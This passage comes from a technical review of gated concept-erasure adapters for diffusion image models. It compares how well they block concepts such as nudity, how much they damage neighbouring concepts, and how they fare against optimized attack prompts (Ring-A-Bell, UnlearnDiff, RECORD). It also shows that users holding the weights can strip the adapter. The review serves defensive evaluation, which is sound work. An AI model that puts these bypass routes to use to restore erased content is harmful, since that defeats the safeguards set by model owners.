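The first part of the edit removes the target's directions, and the second restores whatever those directions share with the neighbours. For instance, if "beagle" and "bluetick" both involve "hound", the edit tries to remove "bluetick" while keeping "hound". The method then reduces attention to any remaining trace of the target and sets the features to zero where the trace is strong.

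This depends on finding the right neighbours. For the breed name "Chow", the search returned "Chi-Chi's", "Lily Chou-Chou" and the name of the businessman Shou Zi Chew, and the erasure failed. When the developers changed the name to "Chow (Dog Breed)", the search returned breeds such as the Pomeranian and the Rough Collie.

Surprisingly, NLCE preserved other concepts better when it erased ten targets than when it erased one. After it erased ten breeds, 91.90% of images of the other breeds were still recognizable, and after it erased ten flowers, 91.83% of images of the other flowers were. With a single target, the figures were between 76% and 84%. This is probably because the single-target edit applies to every prompt, while the multi-target version first checks which targets the prompt mentions and applies only those edits. That check works as a prompt gate, and it may protect neighbouring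 concepts better than the restored directions do. The two experiments erased different sets of concepts, so running the single-target edit with and without the check would be a fairer comparison.

### Sensitive words, harmless images

A gate that uses only the prompt text can open even when the image wouldn't contain the target concept. For example, "nude" in a prompt may refer to a shade of lipstick, and SPM's gate opened for a "Mickey" prompt that produced no Mickey. Conversely, an innocent-looking prompt sometimes produces the target.

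In *DSS* (Dynamic Semantic Steering), Gong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared text-based and feature-based gates on both kinds of disagreement. DSS corrects text embeddings and cross-attention features during generation. Its gate uses features from the first cross-attention layer in the U-Net's middle block, where they combine the prompt with the emerging image.

To set up the gate, a language model writes 256 prompts about the target. The method then picks harmless anchor captions that lie close to the target in the text space, and averages the features of each group. For a new prompt, let a be the cosine similarity between its features and the target average, and b the similarity to the harmless average, with negative values counted as zero. The score is

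S = a/(a + b)

A score above 0.5 means the features are closer to the target. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.6, the score is 0.6. The threshold is halfway between the highest score of any harmless anchor and the lowest score of any target prompt. If these are 0.52 and 0.58, the gate opens above 0.55. The original model runs unchanged when the score is below the threshold.

Because the threshold depends on only two prompts, one unusual example can shift it. For instance, a prompt about nudity that produces a clothed figure could have the lowest score in the target group, which would lower the threshold and make false activations more likely. Checking the images from the 256 prompts before setting the threshold would reduce this risk.

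Gong and colleagues collected prompts that mention the target but produce harmless images, and prompts that don't mention it but produce the target. A good gate should give the second group higher scores. Scores computed from the text overlapped substantially between the groups, but scores from the middle block separated them almost completely. The middle-block scores had an AUC of 0.997, meaning that a random image from the second group scores higher than a random image from the first 99.7% of the time.

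This is strong evidence that image features contain information the prompt lacks, but it doesn't show how much worse a text gate would do in ordinary use, because every test prompt is misleading and most real prompts describe their images fairly well. The AUC also measures only how well the scores rank images, not how many mistakes the gate makes at its chosen threshold.

Ziv and Sharif's warning about newer models also applies to the choice of layer, because a transformer such as FLUX has no U-Net middle block. When Gong and colleagues ran DSS on FLUX, it reduced the share of images containing nudity from 64.4% to 7.2%, but they acknowledge that a new architecture may require choosing and validating the layers again.

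### Why average scores miss damage to neighbours

A nearly unchanged average CLIP score doesn't rule out severe damage to a few images, because everyday captions seldom mention anything close to a particular target. If 30 of 30,000 captions did, and erasure lowered the score of each of those images by 10 points, the average would fall by only 0.01. GLoCE's average fell by that amount, from 31.34 to 31.33, after it erased 50 celebrities.

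GLoCE's other results show that harmless images changed more when their subjects were closer to the target. With the same 50 celebrities erased, the kernel inception distance from the original images (multiplied by 100) was 0.08 for other celebrities, 0.02 for fictional characters and 0.001 for artistic styles. Testing only styles would therefore suggest that the gates had almost no side effects.

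Even tests on concepts close to the erased one can miss the damage if the metric is too coarse. After SPM erased the Chesapeake Bay retriever, its CLIP score in the dog test was 34.96, compared with 34.97 for the original model, but the classifier recognized only 60.43% of the images of other breeds. A picture of the wrong breed still gets a fairly high CLIP score for a dog prompt.

Kernel inception distance has a similar weakness. After NLCE erased camellias, the distance rounded to 0.00, although the classifier no longer recognized about one in six images of other flowers. If the measure pools all the flowers, some can turn into others without changing the overall set much.

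A CLIP score can rise while the images change. After Concept Ablation erased Snoopy, using "dog" as the surrogate, the CLIP score for "dog" rose from 63.73 to 64.55, but the FID for dogs was 96.36, compared with 10.11 for SPM. In one sample from Lyu's group, the image generated from a prompt for graffiti of a dog lost its graffiti style.

The best safeguard is to list the neighbouring concepts in advance and test each one with a classifier that can tell them apart. An average score can hide large differences between neighbours. GLoCE's 74.49% for other dog breeds could mean that every breed lost about a quarter of its images, or that about 24 of the 93 breeds disappeared completely. Anyone who has promised to preserve a particular breed needs the score for that breed.

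### Measuring the gate itself

Only the gate's values can show whether it opened on a harmless prompt, and few developers report them for such prompts. The image isn't enough, because a change may come from a fault in the adapter rather than the gate, and an image can still pass a classifier when the gate has opened.

| Method | Main published evidence on when the gate opens |
|---|---|
| DSS | Gate scores for prompts whose words and images disagree |
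| CASteer, tested by Wu and colleagues | Share of features from non-target concepts that open the gate |
| Semantic Surgery | Presence scores for prompts with the target, a synonym or a replacement |
| UnGuide | The difference in noise predictions that controls the gate, for three prompts |
| GLoCE and NLCE | Maps of gate activity in sample images, with error rates inferred from classifiers |
| SPM, CPE, Gaussian Core LoRA and GRACE | Mostly inferred from finished images |

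The CASteer figures measure false activation most directly because they count how often the gate opened when it should have stayed shut. Scores based on finished images cannot separate these errors from the effect of a weak or strong correction.

When the target survives DSS, Gong and colleagues record whether the gate missed it or the correction failed, but for harmless captions they report only averages, including a CLIP score of 27.03 compared with 27.09 for the original model. This small drop may understate the effect on other harmless prompts, because DSS takes its harmless anchors from COCO captions and the test also uses COCO captions. Since the DSS gate either opens or stays shut, the group could count the harmless captions that open it, and do the same for a list of concepts close to the target.

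## When the gate stays closed on the target concept

If the gate stays closed when a prompt calls for the target concept, the original model draws it as before. How often this happens depends on how the prompt refers to the concept. A prompt may use a synonym or description instead of the name, imply the concept without mentioning it, or be optimized by a program to bring the concept back. Good results on one kind of prompt are weak evidence about the others. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) reports that researchers use "attack success rate" for direct requests, paraphrases and optimized prompts alike, so the metric's name doesn't show which kind was tested.

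### Synonyms and paraphrases

An erasure that works only on the target's usual name will let the target through in everyday use, because someone may ask for a jetliner rather than an airplane without trying to get around the erasure. Xiong and colleagues tested this by erasing each of 10 kinds of object and measuring how often the object still appeared when prompts named it and when prompts used a paraphrase.

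| Method | Object named | Object paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic Surgery | 1.50% | 2.00% |
| MACE | 0.40% | 13.80% |

MACE did slightly better than Semantic Surgery on the names, but its leakage rose more than thirtyfold on the paraphrases. Receler, a small erasure module trained against attacks, leaked on 10.00% of the paraphrases. Semantic Surgery leaked on only 2.00%, but its prompt gate probably isn't the only reason. In Semantic Surgery's threshold test, the default setting leaked on 6.4% of paraphrases, so the 2.00% most likely includes the second pass, in which a detector checks the finished image.

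Semantic Surgery has a gate but no adapter. Among the gated adapters, UnGuide tests synonyms most directly. With its adapter, prompts that named the erased concept produced about 6.6% as many recognizable images as the original model did, and prompts that used synonyms produced about 9.2% as many, a modest difference.

The evidence for SPM, CPE and GLoCE is more limited. Xue and colleagues based their comparison, which included SPM, on lists of synonyms and close neighbours. Lee and colleagues say GLoCE is meant to resist rephrased prompts, among other goals, but the robustness experiments in their main paper use only attack prompts. A short search found no dedicated paraphrase test of any of the three.

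The gates in SPM, CPE and GLoCE would probably respond differently to a prompt that describes the target without naming it. SPM's gate compares the prompt with the target's name, so a description may get only part of the correction. CPE's adversarial training covers embeddings close to the target's, which may not include those of a long description. GLoCE's gate should depend least on wording, because it uses the features of the image being generated. A researcher could easily test these guesses by collecting descriptions from which the original model reliably draws the target, running each method on them with the same seeds, and recording both the images and the gate values.

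### Prompts that imply the concept

The usual test for implied content is the I2P list of 4,703 prompts. Lee and colleagues report NudeNet's detections by body part for both CPE and GLoCE:

| Body parts detected | Original model | CPE | GLoCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armpits, bellies and feet | 381 | 26 | 3 |
| Breasts, buttocks and genitalia | 362 | 14 | 5 |
| Total | 743 | 40 | 8 |

Just over half of the original detections are armpits, bellies and feet, which many owners wouldn't count as nudity. Without them, the gap between CPE and GLoCE narrows, with 14 detections for CPE and 5 for GLoCE. Even CPE's 40 detections come from at most 40 images, which is under 1% of the total if the group generated one image per prompt.

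Lyu and colleagues report an 85.3% reduction for SPM. The equivalent figures are 94.6% for CPE and 98.9% for GLoCE, but several differences prevent a direct ranking:

| | SPM | CPE | GLoCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords erased | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| Detector | NudeNet v3 | NudeNet, threshold 0.6 | NudeNet, threshold 0.6 |
| Reduction in detections | 85.3% | 94.6% | 98.9% |

The number of keywords erased affects the reduction. When Lee's group erased only "nudity" with CPE, the reduction was 91.3%, which closes about a third of the gap between CPE and SPM. The detector could explain some of the remaining gap, since a different version or threshold can change the number of detections for both the original and the edited model.

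The group also made CPE stronger for this test than for celebrities, raising the rank of the correction from 1 to 4, the erasure strength η from 0.3 to 3.0, and the number of adversarial training stages from 5 to 20. Training took about an hour per keyword, compared with seven minutes per celebrity. GLoCE also ran with a stronger correction and a lower threshold than usual, and its CLIP score on everyday captions fell more than CPE's. Some of GLoCE's advantage on nudity may therefore come from a more aggressive edit overall.

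Gong and colleagues tested Gaussian Core LoRA on all seven I2P categories, using the Q16 classifier to flag unsafe images. Prototype-Guided, another erasure method from 2026, was the strongest competitor in every category.

| Category | Original model, unsafe images | Gaussian Core LoRA | Prototype-Guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 21.5% | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| Harassment | 19.3% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Illegal activity | 19.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% |
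| Self-harm | 35.0% | 3.8% | 4.5% |
| Sexual | 55.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Shocking | 41.8% | 7.8% | 7.5% |
| Violence | 39.5% | 5.5% | 6.3% |

The 0.0% for sexual content doesn't show that Gaussian Core LoRA beats GLoCE. It is a percentage of 400 images, made from 100 prompts with four seeds each, while GLoCE's 8 is a count of body parts over the full list of prompts. Q16 and NudeNet also detect different things.

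The paper's abstract gives a 7.95% reduction in average attack success rate compared with the best competitor. That reduction is relative, from 5.03% to 4.63%, a difference of 0.4 percentage points or about 11 of the 2,800 images. The method's lead on harmless captions is more convincing than its lead on erasure.

Harassment fell the least, by about two-thirds. The gate may be partly responsible, because the group used a narrower boundary for hate and harassment than for the other categories, which leaves more requests outside it. But illegal activity fell by only three-quarters, even with the wider boundary. Some of the remaining images may also be harmless ones that Q16 flags by mistake. Running the classifier on images from everyday captions would roughly show how many.

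### Prompts optimized to restore the concept

Attack programs search for prompts that make an edited model produce the erased concept again. To test nudity erasure, Lee's group used Ring-A-Bell, which works without access to the model, and UnlearnDiff, which requires access. The most useful comparison is with AdvUnlearn (*Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, 2024), which has no gate and retrains the text encoder by alternating between finding attacks and erasing the concept under those attacks.

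| Method | What the gate reads | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPE | Prompt tokens | 0% | 30.28% |
| GLoCE | Image features | 0% | 39.44% |
| AdvUnlearn | No gate | – | 21.13% |
| MACE | No gate | 4.26% | 66.90% |
| ESD | No gate | 61.70% | 76.05% |

In the CPE test, the UnlearnDiff attack succeeded on 43 of the 142 prompts with CPE and 30 with AdvUnlearn. GLoCE's attack success rate would correspond to 56 of 142. The two gated methods, CPE and GLoCE, resisted the attack far better than MACE and ESD, but neither matched AdvUnlearn.

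However, AdvUnlearn harms ordinary images more than CPE does. In tests by AdvUnlearn's developers, the CLIP score on everyday captions fell from 0.311 to 0.290, or 2.1 points on the scale Lee's group uses. CPE's score fell by 0.15 points. The two tests used different samples of captions, but the gap is large enough that a model owner who cares more about ordinary users' images than about resisting attacks could reasonably choose CPE.

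CPE did better on narrower targets. Neither program restored Van Gogh's style in any of 50 prompts, while UnlearnDiff succeeded on 2% against AdvUnlearn. Zero successes in 50 prompts is encouraging but doesn't rule out a true rate of several percent. For six erased celebrities, Ring-A-Bell succeeded against CPE in 1.14% of cases.

Lee and colleagues also measured how much of CPE's resistance comes from the gate and how much from adversarial training. These are UnlearnDiff's success rates on nudity:

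| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Without the gate | 79.58% | 52.82% |
| With the gate | 82.39% | 30.28% |

With ordinary training, the gate made no useful difference, and the attack succeeded on four more prompts with it than without it. Adversarial training lowered the attack's success rate by 27 points without the gate and by 52 points with it, probably because it trains the gate to open for altered versions of the target, which lets the module correct those strongly without making the same correction on other concepts.

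*M-ErasureBench* (2025), a benchmark for erasure methods, also suggests that adversarial training is important. Switching from ordinary to optimized prompts raised the target's reappearance rate from 26.5% to 66.7% for ESD and from 18.5% to 36.9% for Unified Concept Editing. For Receler, which uses adversarial training, the rate stayed at about 15%.

GLoCE is an exception because it has no adversarial training, yet its rate of 39.44% is less than half that of CPE with ordinary training. Its gate may catch some attacks because it responds to the image, however strange the prompt is. But GLoCE also erased 12 keywords with a fivefold correction, so the gate may not be the reason for the lower rate.

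Robustness also depends on which part of the model is edited. Attacks on AdvUnlearn succeeded 64.79% of the time when the adversarial training was done in the U-Net, but only 21.13% of the time when it was done in the text encoder. CPE's 30.28% is therefore a good result for a method that works inside the U-Net.

### Why attack rates from different papers don't compare

Gaussian Core LoRA has lower published attack success rates than CPE. In tests by Gong and colleagues, Ring-A-Bell succeeded in 2.0% of images, UnlearnDiff in 10.0%, and a third program, P4D, in 14.5%, compared with 71.5%, 64.3% and 91.0% for the original model. CPE's rate under UnlearnDiff was 30.28%, but the same program gives very different rates for the same method in different papers. *UnHype* (2026), which introduces a LoRA whose weights depend on the prompt, adds another example of this variation.

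| UnlearnDiff on nudity | Lee's group | AdvUnlearn's developers | Gong's group | UnHype's developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 100% | 64.3% | 90.27% |
| ESD | 76.05% | 73.24% | 76.8% | – |
| MACE | 66.90% | – | 11.0% | – |
| AdvUnlearn | 21.13% | 21.13% | – | 3.40% |

MACE's rate is six times as high in Lee's test as in Gong's. In Gong's test, ESD did worse than the unedited model. The groups used different model versions, prompts and classifiers, and Gong's group counted unsafe images across four seeds per prompt. UnHype's own rates, 0.00% under UnlearnDiff and 1.05% under Ring-A-Bell, come from 95 prompts, in a test where AdvUnlearn also looks nearly perfect.

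Comparisons are informative only within one test. In Gong's test, Gaussian Core LoRA clearly leads under Ring-A-Bell, where the next best method had a rate of 6.5%. Under UnlearnDiff, it is practically level with Prototype-Guided (9.3%) and MACE (11.0%).

The method also reduced attack success on newer models, though less evenly:

| Model | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | UnlearnDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL, original | 57.8% | 73.5% | 38.3% |
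| With Gaussian Core LoRA | 14.3% | 18.8% | 16.5% |
| FLUX, original | 44.8% | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| With Gaussian Core LoRA | 9.8% | 15.5% | 18.0% |

On FLUX, the UnlearnDiff rate fell by only about half, and two of the three competing methods did better. Gong and colleagues prove that small changes to a prompt cause only small changes in how the adapter acts, but they acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee resistance to large adversarial changes.

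### Outside tests of SPM

Two other groups have attacked SPM, and it did badly in both tests. The developers of AdvUnlearn used UnlearnDiff. *Rethinking the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure and a New Method* (2025) used its own program, RECORD, with three limits on prompt length, and the ranges below cover all three.

| Erased concept and attack | SPM | ESD | AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh, UnlearnDiff | 88% | 36% | 2% |
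| Church, UnlearnDiff | 94% | 60% | 6% |
| Van Gogh, RECORD | 85.6–95.6% | 26.2–64.0% | 13.6–33.0% |
| Church, RECORD | 89.4–94.8% | 58.0–75.2% | 42.4–57.0% |
| Garbage truck, RECORD | 66.4–72.0% | 26.2–38.8% | 50.0–63.8% |

SPM was easier to attack than ESD in every row. Both groups had an interest in reporting high attack success rates against older methods, since one was promoting a defence and the other an attack. But their results for SPM agree closely, and SPM has no adversarial training that would be expected to make it more resistant.

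Testing with a single attack can make an erasure method look more robust than it is. AdvUnlearn's attack success rate for churches was 6% under UnlearnDiff but at least 42% under RECORD. CPE's rates of zero for Van Gogh could also rise under a different attack. A search found no attack results for CPE or GLoCE from other laboratories, so the only evidence of their robustness so far comes from their developers.

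### Was the gate closed, or was the edit too weak?

A leaked image doesn't show which part of the system failed. Gong and colleagues give a formula that separates the two causes. Let C* be the ideal correction for a prompt, C the adapter's correction with the gate fully open, and g the gate's value. If the prompt calls for the target, the error in the applied correction is

gC − C* = g(C − C*) + (g − 1)C*

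The first term on the right comes from the edit and the second from the gate. For example, suppose the ideal correction to one number in a layer is −2.0.

| Gate | Correction with gate fully open | Correction applied | Error from the edit | Error from the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −2.0 | −0.4 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 1 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −1.6 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The top two rows apply the same correction, so their images would be identical. In the bottom row, the half-closed gate halves the error attributed to the edit. Opening the gate fully would remove the gate's error but raise the edit's error from 0.2 to 0.4.

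A direct test of whether a leak comes from the gate or the edit is to record the gate's value for each leaked image, then regenerate the image with the same prompt and seed while holding the gate at 1. If the target disappears, the gate caused the leak, and if it remains, the edit is too weak. When many adapters are installed, the test should open only the target's adapter, because the original leak may have come from selecting the wrong one.

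The test has to use the adapter without retraining it. In the ablation with 50 celebrities, CPE leaked much more without its gate, but Lee's group had trained a different correction for that version, so the result doesn't show what the original correction would do with its gate held open.

GLoCE comes closer, because it calculates its replacement features separately from its gate. In the two-person test, the erased celebrity was recognizable in about 7 of 600 images with the gate and 4 without it, so more than half of the leaks seem to come from the edit. In the same experiments, raising the gate's threshold and weakening the replacement both increased leakage, and face recognition can't distinguish leaks caused by closed gates from those caused by weak edits.

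When Gong's group tested Gaussian Core LoRA on violence, raising the rank of the adapter's adjustable core from 2 to 4 and then 6 reduced unsafe images from 8.3% to 6.4% and then 5.5%. The gate was the same each time, so the improvement must have come from the edit. Widening the gate's boundary from the default to cover all the training prompts left the rate at 5.5%. Most of the remaining leaks are therefore probably weak edits or classifier mistakes, although some test prompts may lie outside even the widest boundary.

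In CPE's tests with ordinary training, the UnlearnDiff attack succeeded on 79.58% of prompts without a gate and 82.39% with one, so a closed gate can't be the only reason the attack works on the gated version. Measuring the gate values on the 43 prompts that still succeeded after adversarial training would help the model's owner choose a fix. More varied training examples might help if the gate was closed, but the correction itself would need to be stronger if the gate was open.

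Changing the seed can also help distinguish a weak edit from a gate that doesn't open enough, provided the gate reads only the prompt, as in SPM, CPE and Gaussian Core LoRA. The gate then has the same value for every seed, so if the target appears with only some seeds, the correction is strong enough for some starting noise but not all. If the gate is near 1, this suggests that the edit is too weak. If the gate is half open, either the gate or the edit could be responsible. This test doesn't work for GLoCE, because a new seed changes the image features and therefore the gate.

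*Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) kept each erasure method's objective and changed only how training sampled the starting noise. This lowered the Ring-A-Bell attack's success rate from 45.68% to 35.55% for ESD and from 53.13% to 32.38% for EAP. ESD has no gate, so its improvement came entirely from a better edit. Similar sampling might help gated adapters whose gates open correctly but whose corrections fail on some seeds.

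### Removing the adapter

Someone who has the model's files may not need a clever prompt to recover an erased concept, because the owner can't merge a gated adapter into the weights like an ordinary LoRA. With an ordinary LoRA, the owner can publish just the merged matrix W + BA. A gated layer uses W + g(p)BA, which changes with the prompt p. If the gate is 1 for a portrait of an erased celebrity and 0 for a bowl of soup, the layer needs W + BA for the portrait and W for the soup, so no single matrix works for both. CPE's gate also varies by token, and GLoCE's by image region. The owner therefore has to supply the original weights intact, and anyone who can edit the files or the code can switch off the adapter and recover the original model exactly.

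Lyu and colleagues call safety checkers for finished images easy to circumvent, and Lee's group points out in both papers that users can disable filters and guidance. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to SPM, CPE and GLoCE, because users can remove the adapters. Lyu's group presents leaving the original model intact as an advantage, and it is one for an owner who wants to reuse an adapter or withdraw it later.

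How much removability matters depends on who holds the files.

| Deployment | Can a user remove the adapter? | Does removal expose anything new? |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service that accepts only prompts | No | – |
| Download based on a public model, such as Stable Diffusion v1.4 | Yes | No, the original is already available |
| First public release of a new model | Yes | Yes, the unerased model |
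| App that runs a private model on the user's device | Yes, with some technical skill | Yes, the unerased model |

Being able to remove the adapter is harmless in a hosted service and can be useful, because the operator can add or update targets without retraining the model. If the model is a download based on a public one, folding the edit into the weights would achieve little, since a determined user can get the original elsewhere. The adapter still helps people who don't want to see the erased concept.

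Users can remove a gated adapter, which is a serious weakness when a company releases a new model. Every user would receive the unerased weights. Folding the edit into the weights is better in that case, but it isn't secure either. UnlearnDiff restored nudity in roughly three-quarters of its attempts on ESD, which changes the weights directly. AdvUnlearn's protection is in the text encoder, which a user could replace with the public original.

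The deployment also affects which attack results matter. UnlearnDiff needs access to the model, and anyone with that access could remove CPE or GLoCE instead. Its success rates of 30.28% against CPE and 39.44% against GLoCE therefore matter mainly if prompts found on one copy also work on a hosted copy. For a service that keeps its files private, Ring-A-Bell is the more realistic test, though ordinary paraphrases probably produce the erased concept more often than either attack.
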